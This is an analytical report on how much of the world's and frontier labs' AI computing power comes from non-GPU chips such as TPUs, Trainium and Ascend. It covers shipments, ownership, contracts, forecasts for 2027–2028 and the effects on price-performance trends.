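World capacity is still growing fast, though more slowly than in 2023. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts the rate for 2023 at roughly sixfold a year. An older Epoch AI trend of 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7–4.1) covers the whole period since 2022, so it combines the 2023 surge with the slower growth since.

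For the non-GPU share to rise, non-GPU shipments have to grow faster than that. TPUs are the easiest family to check because You estimated Broadcom's shipments at 1 million H100e in its second fiscal quarter of 2026 and 2 million in its third. Converting the 2025 table to the same fiscal quarters gives a year-on-year comparison:

| Period | TPUs in 2025 (H100e) | TPUs in 2026 (H100e) | Growth | TPU share of all shipments, 2025 | TPU share of all shipments, 2026 |
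|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–April | 0.5 million | 1.0 million | 2.0× | 19% | 15% |
| May–July | 0.7 million | 2.0 million | 2.9× | 21% | 25% |
| Both quarters | 1.2 million | 3.0 million | 2.5× | 20% | 20% |

The 2026 shares assume that total shipments were 2.5 times those of a year earlier, or about 6.7 million H100e in the first of the two quarters and 8 million in the second. Over the two quarters combined, TPU shipments grew at the same rate as the market, so their share didn't change. The doubling between the two quarters looks less dramatic because TPUs had fallen behind in the first.

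Including the other chip families brings the non-GPU share of May–July shipments to about 30%, close to the share for all of 2025. Trainium adds 0.2–0.4 million H100e, depending on the mix of Trainium2 and Trainium3, and Ascend adds about 0.13 million if Huawei's output stayed at its 2025 level.

The stock share can be updated similarly. The stock of TPUs was 3.1 million H100e in early November 2025. Broadcom probably shipped another 0.9 million in the following quarter, since it shipped 0.8 and 1.0 million in the quarters on either side. Another 3 million in the next two quarters brought the total to about 7 million by early August 2026. By then, Trainium had reached perhaps 1.5–1.9 million H100e and Ascend about 1 million.

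Li found that total computing power grew 2.6 times in a year. Applying that factor to the August 2025 stock gives about 35 million, and adding up shipments on the 2.5-times trend gives 37 million. The non-GPU share was therefore about 26–28%, too close to the 27% at the end of 2025 to show a change. The TPU share had risen slightly, from 18% to 19–20%, while the Ascend share had fallen.

At this rate, the stock will probably pass 50 million H100e by the end of 2026. That is more than the 45 million assumed earlier, so the smaller families are even less likely to exceed 10% of the stock.

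The share may well have started rising again after August. Broadcom's forecast for its fourth quarter implies TPU shipments of about 2.6 million H100e if prices and the average speed per chip stay the same. That would be 3.2 times the figure for the same months of 2025, and about 27% of all shipments if the market stays on its trend.

But shares from one or two quarters are sensitive to the timing of new chips. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, when Blackwell arrived, Nvidia's computing power rose by 49% on 13% more chips. TPU computing power rose by 55% in the same quarter as the v6e replaced older versions, which offset Nvidia's gain. In 2026, by contrast, Google was switching to faster chips while Nvidia, according to Epoch AI, had not recognised any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July. Epoch AI suggests that this lull may explain some signs of slower market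 growth. If the market grew more slowly than 2.5 times a year, the non-GPU share of mid-2026 shipments was higher than 30%, but much of that gain could disappear once Rubin ships in volume.

### Who owns the non-GPU chips

The world share is an average of very different companies. The next table gives rough holdings at the end of 2025, in H100e.

| Owner | All accelerators | Non-GPU accelerators | Non-GPU share |
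|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 3.7 million | about 74% |
| Amazon | 2.2 million | 0.9 million | about 42% |
| Microsoft | about 3 million | at most 0.1 million | under 4% |
| Meta | about 2 million | at most 0.2 million | under 10% |
| Chinese companies | 1.1 million | 0.7 million | about 65% |
| Everyone else | about 7 million | close to zero | close to zero |

Google's figures come directly from Epoch AI. The others are reconstructed from Epoch AI's estimates of who buys Nvidia's chips. In 2025, Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta for 13%, and Amazon and Google for about 9% each. Epoch AI treats the two alike, so Amazon should have about as much Nvidia computing power as Google, or 1.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 chips bring its total to 2.2 million H100e.

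The split between Google and Amazon is uncertain. In early 2025, Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Amazon accounted for 7.5% of Nvidia's total revenue and Google's parent company for 5.6%. Either company might also have cut back on GPUs as it built more of its own chips. Epoch AI thinks a large cut is unlikely, partly because The Information reported that each had placed Blackwell orders worth $10 billion or more. An order of $10 billion was about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2025.

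Microsoft and Meta use GPUs for nearly all of their AI compute. They are also the main buyers of AMD's Instinct chips, which are GPUs too. Epoch AI leaves Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA out of its comparison of the four companies because the volumes are small. The limits in the table come from the generous guesses used earlier for the smaller chip families.

Google alone accounts for about 69% of the world's non-GPU computing power. Without Google, the non-GPU share would be only 11%. The global figure therefore depends heavily on one company's purchasing and is a poor guide to what a typical data-centre operator uses.

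The growth of custom chips also explains much of the increasing concentration of AI computing power. Epoch AI found that the five largest US hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Over the same period, the share from TPUs and Trainium2 rose from about 16% to 23%, which accounts for nearly the entire increase. The hyperscalers' GPUs stayed at a little under half of the world's computing power.

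In 2026, Google is no longer the only owner of TPUs. Anthropic agreed to buy about 400,000 Ironwood chips directly. These provide 0.9 million H100e of compute, about an eighth of the total for all TPUs shipped by August. As they arrive, Google's share of the TPU stock will fall, but this change in ownership will not affect the non-GPU share of the world's AI chips.

China has a high non-GPU share because export controls limit its access to GPUs. Its official Nvidia purchases, mostly H20s and H800s, total about 0.38 million H100e in the sales table, compared with 0.71 million for Ascend. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024. If most were H100s, counting them would lower China's non-GPU share from 65% to around 60%.

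A newer Epoch AI dataset suggests that China may have more chips than this. Bogaart and colleagues report that the dataset, which is based on customs records and domestic production, places about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 in China and 72% in the United States. The earlier estimate was that Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the newer one counts chips by location rather than by owner and covers a later period. If the whole gap consisted of Ascends that the earlier estimate missed, the world's non-GPU share at the end of 2025 would have been about 30%. Huawei's shortage of memory makes that unlikely, and most of the missing chips are probably GPUs.

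### Why published shares disagree

Different units explain most of the conflict between published figures. The third quarter of 2025 is the last one that Epoch AI's table covers in full, and it gives three very different divisions of the same shipments:

| Chips | Share of chips | Share of computing power | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 42% | 64% | 79% |
| AMD | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| TPU | 32% | 21% | 7% |
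| Trainium2 | 13% | 6% | 3% |
| Ascend | 8% | 4% | 7% |
| **All non-GPU** | **53%** | **31%** | **17%** |

Non-GPU chips were a majority of AI accelerators by count but a sixth of the market by spending. Their share of the count is high because they were slower on average, and their share of spending is low because Google and Amazon avoid Nvidia's margin. Nvidia's share of computing power can therefore be much smaller than its large share of revenue.

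Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70%, which is between the figures in the last two columns. Estimates of the market's revenue depend on whether they include networking, complete servers or the internal value of custom chips, so an exact match is unlikely.

TrendForce projects that ASIC servers will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. Its closeness to the 27% non-GPU share of the stock is a coincidence, because TrendForce counts servers shipped in one year, regardless of their speed. If non-GPU chips are about half of all accelerators and ASIC servers are only 28% of servers, the average ASIC server would need to hold nearly three times as many chips as the average GPU server. More likely, TrendForce includes many servers with cheaper GPU cards, which Epoch AI doesn't track.

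Epoch AI put Nvidia's share of total computing power at over 60% on its January 2026 page and at over 66% in a later overview. The reduction in the Trainium2 estimate explains much of the difference. Correcting the old figure of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips raised Nvidia's share of the September 2025 stock from about 64% to 67%.

*The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) puts the tracked total at 2.5 million H100e in the first quarter of 2024 and 21.3 million at the end of 2025, which agrees reasonably well with Epoch AI's data. The 2.5 million figure matches the sum of Epoch AI's January table almost exactly, so Cuofano probably used the same data, and the agreement adds little independent support. With 21.3 million as the total, the non-GPU share would be 25%.

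### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Most public forecasts count TPUs or servers rather than computing power. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) forecasts that server shipments from the ten largest custom-chip programmes will triple between 2024 and 2027, growing 44% a year, with Google's programme still the largest. The market's total computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year, so custom chips can keep their share if the computing power of each server grows about 1.7-fold a year. The computing power of the average TPU shipped has grown faster than that so far, from 0.33 H100e in 2024 to 0.95 in 2025 and 2.5 in the third fiscal quarter of 2026.

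TrendForce's *Google Led TPU Innovation with Patent Spike* forecasts that TPU shipments will grow by more than 40% in 2026. Epoch AI's table implies about 2.9 million TPUs in 2025, more than in the simplified example above because nearly nine-tenths of them were the cheap v6e. Growth of 40% would take that to about 4 million. But Broadcom seems likely to ship at most 2.8 million in its 2026 fiscal year, and MediaTek may add 0.4 million. By these estimates, the number of TPUs will grow by only about 10% in 2026, even though their computing power more than doubles. TrendForce therefore probably starts from a lower count for 2025.

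Forecasts for later years are much higher. Duprey (2026), in *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027*, reports a projection of 8.8 million TPUs. *DRAM Demand to Surge 27%, TPU Shipments May Exceed 35M Units* cites unnamed analysts who expect shipments to rise from about 4.3 million in 2026 to over 35 million by 2028. Both forecasts count chips rather than give a share of AI compute, but they are large enough to check against the supply chain.

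Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. The table assumes 20 chips per packaging wafer, as before, and uses Ironwood's rated power of 960 watts.

| Forecast | TPUs | Packaging wafers | Rated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4.3 million | 215,000 | 4 GW |
| 2027 | 8.8 million | 440,000 | 8 GW |
| 2028 | 35 million | 1,750,000 | 34 GW |

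Broadcom has 150,000 of TSMC's roughly one million packaging wafers for 2026, and MediaTek could have as many by 2027. To meet the 2027 forecast, Broadcom would then have to nearly double its allocation, to 290,000 wafers, and use all of it for TPUs. That would be difficult, though possible if TSMC keeps expanding.

Revenue provides a slightly stricter test. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that the company's chief executive, Hock Tan, said AI revenue could double next year. Broadcom's AI revenue for fiscal 2026 should be at most $60 billion, so doubling it would give at most $120 billion. If 65% of that came from custom accelerators, 90% of the accelerator revenue came from TPUs, and every TPU sold for $12,000, Broadcom would ship 5.9 million TPUs. MediaTek's 150,000 wafers would add 3 million, for a total of 8.9 million. The forecast is therefore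 consistent with revenue only under favourable values for nearly every assumption. Broadcom will also sell complete systems to Anthropic at a higher price per chip, and some of its revenue will come from new chips for OpenAI and Meta. A total of about 6–8 million TPUs seems more realistic.

The 2028 figure fails these tests by a wide margin. It would take 1.75 times TSMC's entire packaging output for 2026, and larger future chips would need even more wafers. Those TPUs would have more than three times the rated power of all the chips in Epoch AI's first count, which came to over 10 gigawatts. Broadcom's known orders are large but far below this level. Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* lists 5 gigawatts for Anthropic in the coming year and another 10 the year after. Even if those 10 gigawatts powered only chips, Google and its other customers would have to take the remaining 24. Someone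 might have misread a cumulative total as annual shipments, which would make the forecast less extreme but still very high.

OpenAI's and Meta's chips would add to the non-GPU share from 2027. According to MarketBeat, Broadcom has committed to deploying 1.3 gigawatts for OpenAI in 2027, and deliveries of Meta's first gigawatt should start in the second half of that year. At Ironwood's rated power, OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts would come to about 3.2 million H100e.

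Even under the optimistic TPU forecast for 2027, GPUs would probably still provide more compute than non-GPU chips. The forecast 8.8 million TPUs would provide 22 million H100e, at 2.5 H100e each. If the market keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, total shipments in 2027 will be about 82 million H100e, and TPUs would make up 27% of them, compared with about 20% in 2026. With Trainium, Ascend and OpenAI's chip included, the non-GPU share of shipments might reach 35–40%. That would raise the non-GPU share of the total stock from 28% at the end of 2026 to 32–35% at the end of 2027. Faster TPUs or a slower GPU market would make this share higher, and a strong first year for Rubin would make it lower.

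## The non-GPU share of frontier labs' compute and training runs

At the end of 2025, non-GPU chips provided about a third of the computing power used by the five largest frontier labs (plausible range 25–44%). Google DeepMind and Anthropic accounted for nearly all of this non-GPU compute. Each got roughly three-quarters of its compute from non-GPU chips, while OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) got almost none.

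A claim such as "Anthropic runs on Trainium" could refer to all the compute the lab uses, including what it uses to serve customers. It could also refer only to the compute for research and training, or to the chips that trained one model. The evidence is best for total compute and worst for individual models.

### How much compute each lab used

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute available to each lab, whether owned or rented. A rented chip counts even when it is idle. Developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026), so most of the estimates start from electric power or the parent company's purchases.

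OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has published its power capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks these figures most likely cover only IT equipment, but gives a 10% chance that they cover whole facilities. Because OpenAI rented almost only Nvidia chips, Epoch AI divides each year's new power among Nvidia's models in proportion to Nvidia's sales, allowing about three months for installation. An H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other IT equipment. A GB200 needs about 2.1 kilowatts but does 2.5 times as much arithmetic. A megawatt therefore provides about 690 H100 equivalents (H100e) if it powers H100s and 1,210 if it powers GB200s.

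This method gives an estimate of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI. A separate calculation gives 1.64 million, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025 and rental prices at the time.

Anthropic's power figure comes from a competitor. In a memo to its investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 accounted for 52% of that power, with a range of 35–70%, based mainly on the size of Project Rainier. It estimates that a megawatt of Trainium2 is worth 754 H100e, and a megawatt of Anthropic's other chips about 977:

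1,377 MW × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) ≈ 1.19 million H100e

Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e. The power figure matters more, and there is some reason to doubt it. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025 as OpenAI did, but the estimate implies 68% as much computing capacity. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or that Trainium and TPUs cost it less than GPUs cost OpenAI.

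The Trainium2 part of the estimate does fit a later disclosure. It implies about 820,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of December, and Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using over a million. Epoch AI thinks the Indiana site alone added the equivalent of about 300,000 chips in the first half of the year.

For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the 4.98 million H100e that Google owned and estimates that 69% of it, or 3.42 million, was running. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, which includes business customers' use of Gemini. Epoch AI therefore estimates that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and that DeepMind used 57% of the rest. Together, these shares equal 46% of the running compute, or 1.58 million H100e. The 35% and 57% figures are largely guesswork, and the 90% interval for the total is 1.0 million to 2.5 million.

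Epoch AI treats Meta similarly. Meta owned 2.31 million H100e, of which about 1.72 million was running. Roughly half of the running compute went to Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the rest went mainly to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. With a little rented compute, the lab had 1.0 million H100e. SpaceXAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because nearly all of it was in the two Colossus data centres in Memphis, whose GPU counts SpaceX has largely disclosed. The total is 635,000 H100e in Epoch AI's documentation and 615,000 in the launch announcement, but the difference is too small to matter here.

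### The labs' non-GPU share

The five labs together used about 6.15 million H100e. To estimate the non-GPU share, we assume that DeepMind had the same mix of chips as Google as a whole (75% TPUs) and that TPUs made up half of Anthropic's compute outside Trainium2. Epoch AI doesn't make either assumption.

| Lab | Used compute (H100e) | Non-GPU chips (H100e) | Non-GPU share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | close to zero | close to zero |
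| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.19 million (TPU) | 75% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.54 million (Trainium2), 0.32 million (TPU) | 73% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | close to zero | close to zero |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | close to zero | close to zero |
| **All five** | **6.15 million** | **2.05 million** | **33%** |

DeepMind's TPUs and Anthropic's Trainium2 chips make up 28% of the frontier labs' total compute. Anthropic's TPUs are harder to count because neither Anthropic nor Google has published how many Anthropic was renting. A digest of SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (2025) quotes SemiAnalysis as saying that Google Cloud served most of Anthropic's fast-growing inference. That suggests Anthropic used many TPUs, although Google Cloud also rents out GPUs. If the rest of Anthropic's compute had all been TPUs, the labs' non-GPU share would have been 39%,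 but Anthropic also used Nvidia GPUs.

The next table varies one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values. The ranges for the TPU shares are judgements, and the other ranges are Epoch AI's 90% intervals.

| Input | Range | Labs' non-GPU share |
|---|---|---|
| TPU share of DeepMind's compute | 60–100% | 30–40% |
| DeepMind's total compute | 1.0–2.5 million H100e | 29–39% |
| TPU share of Anthropic's compute outside Trainium2 | 20–80% | 30–37% |
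| Anthropic's total compute | 0.8–1.7 million H100e | 31–37% |
| Meta's total compute | 0.6–1.6 million H100e | 30–36% |
| OpenAI's total compute | 1.3–2.2 million H100e | 31–36% |
| Trainium2's share of Anthropic's power | 35–70% | 32–35% |

If these errors are independent, the combined range is about 25–44%. The upper half seems more likely, because DeepMind probably used a higher proportion of TPUs than Google as a whole. Google had about 0.85 million H100e of running GPUs, and on Epoch AI's figures about 1.1 million H100e of its cloud capacity went to uses other than DeepMind's models. Outside customers could therefore have rented all of those GPUs plus about 0.26 million H100e of TPUs, which is close to the amount assumed for Anthropic. In that extreme case, DeepMind would have run entirely on TPUs.

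Epoch AI leaves out the compute that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which may have equaled as much as 25% of OpenAI's own compute. Including it, and assuming it all ran on GPUs, would lower the labs' non-GPU share from 33% to 31%. Epoch AI does include the compute that runs Claude on other companies' cloud services, because Anthropic pays for it.

AMD's GPUs made up about a fifth of Meta's chips by computing power, which raises the labs' non-Nvidia share to about 36%.

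The labs' non-GPU share was probably a little higher than the world's, which was 27% of delivered chips, though the ranges overlap. Frontier labs used less than half of the non-GPU compute that makers had delivered, 2.05 million H100e of roughly 5.4 million. The rest was at Chinese companies, in Google's and Amazon's other businesses, or not yet installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) similarly found that the five labs probably used less than half of the world's running compute across all kinds of chips.

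### Compute for research and training

A lab divides its chips between research and development (R&D), which includes training, and inference for users. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between the two, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent a larger share on R&D. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

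These figures allow a rough estimate for three of the labs. OpenAI had about 0.9 million H100e for R&D at the end of 2025. Epoch AI infers from Google's accounts that DeepMind had about 1 million. If Anthropic used two-thirds of its compute for R&D, it had 0.8 million for that purpose. If each lab's R&D compute had the same chip mix as its total compute, about half of the three labs' R&D compute was non-GPU (1.3 million of 2.7 million H100e). This is slightly higher than the 45% non-GPU share of all the compute they used, because OpenAI, which used GPUs, devoted a larger part of its compute to inference.

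Labs may not use every chip for the same mix of work. Anthropic calls Amazon its primary training partner, while SemiAnalysis thought Google handled most of Anthropic's inference. Anthropic's R&D would then rely more on Trainium and its inference more on TPUs, but neither chip is a GPU, so the non-GPU share would not change. How Anthropic uses its GPUs matters more. The non-GPU share of the three labs' R&D compute would be 46% if those GPUs all did research and 57% if they all did inference.

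Even a precise figure for the non-GPU share of a lab's R&D compute wouldn't show which chips trained a given model. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and it sees the same pattern at other labs. A lab could run thousands of small experiments on one kind of chip and its largest training run on another.

### The chips behind named models

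Some developers name the hardware they used for a training run. The table lists examples from Epoch AI's documentation and developers' technical reports.

| Model | Developer | Disclosed training hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | Meta | 16,000 Nvidia H100s |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (never released) | Meta | 32,000 Nvidia H100s |
| Grok 2 | xAI | 20,000 Nvidia H100s |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2,048 Nvidia H800s |
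| Gemini 2.5 | Google | several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei | about 6,000 Ascend chips |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic says it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, but that statement doesn't specify which chip trained which version. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes software that Anthropic built to assign work to its cloud providers' different chips, which now include AMD's GPUs. With such software, Anthropic could easily use several kinds of chip to develop a single model.

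A lab's overall fleet sometimes indicates which chips trained its models, even if the lab hasn't said. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI had no significant non-Nvidia capacity in 2025, so OpenAI's models from that year were almost certainly trained on GPUs. The same reasoning applies to SpaceXAI but not to Anthropic, which had enough of at least two kinds of chip for a very large training run.

That gap makes any share of training runs unreliable, because runs differ so much in size. Suppose Anthropic had used half of its Trainium2 chips, about 270,000 H100e, to train one model. If the run lasted as long as Llama 3's and used the same fraction of the chips' peak speed, it would have done about 17 times as much computing as Llama 3's. In a list of 17 Llama-sized runs on GPUs and this one on Trainium2, non-GPU chips would have trained 6% of the models but done half of the computing. An analyst who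 left out the Trainium2 run because its hardware was undisclosed would get a non-GPU share of zero.

Epoch AI's database of notable models records training compute and hardware where they are known, but Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, which account for the largest runs. An average that weighted each kind of chip by the size of its runs would therefore mostly reflect developers that publish details, such as Meta and DeepSeek. Many of those developers use GPUs, so the result would probably understate the non-GPU share. The R&D estimate of about half is a better guide to what frontier labs train on, despite its rough assumptions.

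### Chips in published research

Research papers give a very different impression. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts mentions of particular chips in open AI papers, with figures after 1 June projected. Its total for 2026 is 49,339 mentions, of which 44,715 (91%) are of Nvidia chips. Mentions of TPUs fell by 7% while Google's TPU shipments were growing rapidly.

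The remaining 9% is mostly non-GPU chips, but it also includes 472 mentions of AMD and 998 of Apple, whose chips researchers use in ordinary Macs. Without those two, at most about 6% of mentions are of non-GPU accelerators. Huawei's Ascend 910 had 213, up from 137, and Cerebras had 242. Some of these numbers are weak evidence of outside demand, since papers that use a startup's chips often have authors from the startup.

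The gap between 6% of mentions and a third of the labs' compute has several causes. A mention counts the same whether the work ran on one graphics card or ten thousand TPUs. The biggest labs publish little of their best work, and researchers who reach a model through a cloud service often can't tell which chips it runs on. The index also reflects which chips academics can get. Its most-mentioned Nvidia chip is still the A100, from 2020, with over 15,000 mentions, compared with about 900 for the B-series Blackwell chips it tracks. Mentions are a poor measure of where AI computing happens, though they give a reasonable idea of which hardware researchers know how to program.

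### New contracts in 2026

Anthropic expanded its capacity on all three kinds of chip in 2026. In April it signed for up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon capacity, with nearly one gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 due by the end of the year. Its October 2025 agreement for up to a million TPUs covers over a gigawatt in 2026, and an April 2026 contract adds about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, according to Converge Digest. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) compares the October 2025 agreement to OpenAI's GPU site in Abilene, Texas, which also has about a gigawatt.

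In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent GPUs from a competitor, SpaceX, taking all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone has about 280,000 H100e. Forlini reports that further deals by October brought the total to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, or about $35 billion a year. SpaceX's published price for renting 110,000 GPUs to Google, equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, is $920 million a month. At that price, $35 billion a year would pay for about 0.9 million H100e.

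The table gives rough totals for Anthropic based on these contracts, in millions of H100e. It counts the Trainium gigawatt as new capacity and converts it at Trainium2's efficiency, which is conservative because some of the chips will be Trainium3.

| Date and assumption | Trainium | TPU | GPU | Non-GPU share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 73% |
| Mid-2026, if no new TPUs had arrived | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 63% |
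| End of 2026, with half of the million TPUs running | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 70% |
| End of 2026, with all of them running | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 76% |

Anthropic's non-GPU share may therefore have dipped mid-year, because SpaceX's GPUs were already running while most of the TPUs were still on order. It will probably end the year close to its level at the start. The totals in the last two rows, 4.0 and 5.1 million H100e, are plausible. Epoch AI wrote in May that forecasts of the two leading labs' power capacity suggested roughly fourfold growth in computing power in 2026, which would take Anthropic to about 4.8 million.

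OpenAI signed large contracts for non-GPU chips but had less of that capacity in use. Its 750-megawatt contract with Cerebras was announced in January 2026, and its agreement for two gigawatts of Trainium dates from the same year. Jalapeño, the chip OpenAI designed with Broadcom, is further from use. OpenAI unveiled it in June 2026 and described results from early testing. The companies took nine months to get from design to production. The chip is for inference only, so it won't change which chips OpenAI trains on.

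Google moved slightly in the opposite direction by renting GPUs from SpaceX starting in October. The rented GPUs are a small addition to Google's fleet and may be for cloud customers rather than DeepMind. Epoch AI cites an industry analyst's claim that a TPU shortage has also forced Google to buy large numbers of Nvidia GPUs.

### Contracted and running capacity

Many of the deals are measured in gigawatts. Air Street Press lists 26 gigawatts for OpenAI, with 10 from Nvidia, 6 from AMD and 10 of the chip designed with Broadcom. Nvidia's and AMD's chips are GPUs, so the non-GPU share of those contracts is 38%. Air Street Press correctly concludes that most of OpenAI's contracted capacity is now non-Nvidia, but that majority includes AMD's GPUs.

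The index lists 1 gigawatt of Nvidia chips and 5 gigawatts of other chips for Anthropic but, by its own account, omits part of the Trainium and TPU commitments. The table below adds the missing deals, including about 1 gigawatt for the SpaceX GPUs.

| Lab | GPUs contracted | Non-GPU chips contracted | Non-GPU share of contracts | Non-GPU share of used compute, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 GW | 12.75 GW | 44% | close to zero |
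| Anthropic | 2 GW | 9.5 GW | 83% | 73% |
| Both | 18 GW | 22.25 GW | 55% | 29% |

Most of the compute these two labs have contracted for is non-GPU, but the chips they were using at the end of 2025 were mostly GPUs. The contracted amounts could rise, because Broadcom's forecast of Anthropic's demand for 2027 and 2028 is well above the TPU contracts in the table (22V Research, 2026). However, some of the contracted amounts are maximums, and the deals run for different numbers of years.

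Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing shows that a lab can contract for far more compute than it is using. By 30 June 2026, the company had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). That equals about 14 years of spending at the rate of the second quarter, when its compute cost $5.6 billion. These sums can't be converted directly into chips from the filing, because the published contracts redact the price of each TPU pod and the units that measure Amazon's capacity, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

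Some contracts are more credible than others because they have financing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's own buildout, including leases on more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. Broadcom will also accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash rent for the chips it leases to the company. Lenders have already committed money to those TPUs, while much of OpenAI's 10 gigawatts depends on a chip that has not yet shipped in volume.

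Air Street Press warns that orders for Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell systems, the family that includes the GB200, have also been slow to become working clusters. Its index counts 100,128 Grace-Blackwell GPUs deployed by July 2026, under 5% of the total it tracks. That percentage is far too low for the industry as a whole. Nvidia had shipped three million Blackwell packages by October 2025, and Epoch AI believes Colossus 2 alone was running 110,000 GB200s by then, which the index still lists as under installation. The index covers only clusters with a known operator and size, and it appears to record them late.

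Running capacity can instead give a rough projection for the end of 2026. If OpenAI's compute quadruples, it will have about 7 million H100e. If a quarter of its Trainium contract is running by then, non-GPU chips will make up about 5% of that. Anthropic would have 4.8 million H100e, about 73% of it from non-GPU chips. The two labs' combined non-GPU share would be 33%, up from 29% a year earlier. Any larger increase would have to come mostly from Anthropic growing faster than OpenAI. If Anthropic also reached 7 million H100e, the combined share would be 39%, assuming neither lab's mix of chips changed.

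## What a growing share does to price-performance trends

A rising non-GPU share lowers the average price of AI computing power even if no chip gets cheaper or faster, because Google and Amazon obtain their own chips for much less than Nvidia charges for GPUs. If only chip prices are counted, raising the non-GPU share from 20% to 40% lowers the average price by about as much as five months of normal improvement. This composition effect is much smaller when the price also includes servers, buildings and electricity.

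### How analysts fit the trends

Price-performance is the number of operations per second a chip delivers per dollar. The usual way to measure its growth is to plot each chip's price-performance against its release date on a logarithmic scale and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the growth rate. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu did this for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022) and found a doubling about every 2.5 years, or 32% a year. Epoch AI has applied the method to just the leading data-centre GPUs, dividing the launch price of an eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight and adjusting for inflation. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a similar rate.

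Each chip model is one point on a price-performance plot, however many units are sold, so a change in the mix of chips can't move the trend line. Most non-GPU chips are also missing from these plots. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses launch prices and excludes TPUs. Epoch AI's hardware database includes TPUs, but it takes release prices from news coverage and price archives, and chips without a price are left out of the fit. Google and Amazon never published list prices for their chips because they rented them out instead of selling them.

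The current headline figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (updated November 2026), uses a different method. It puts price-performance growth at 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval 36–66%), a doubling every 1.7 years. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total processing performance of all the chips sold by what their buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. The data cover 24 chips, including TPUs and Trainium2 at their estimated cost to Google and Amazon. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell GPUs came to dominate sales.

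This average depends on the mix of chips sold, because it gives more weight to chips that sell more. But custom chips explain little of the growth. Epoch AI publishes each chip's quarterly spending and performance per dollar, so the same line can be fitted to Nvidia's chips alone (the A100, H100/H200, H20, GB200 and GB300). It can also be refitted using 8-bit operations instead of total processing performance, which removes the advantage the GB300 gets from its very fast 4-bit arithmetic.

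| Chips included | Growth in total processing performance per dollar | Growth in 8-bit operations per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 49% a year | 40% a year |
| Nvidia's five main lines | 48% a year | 36% a year |

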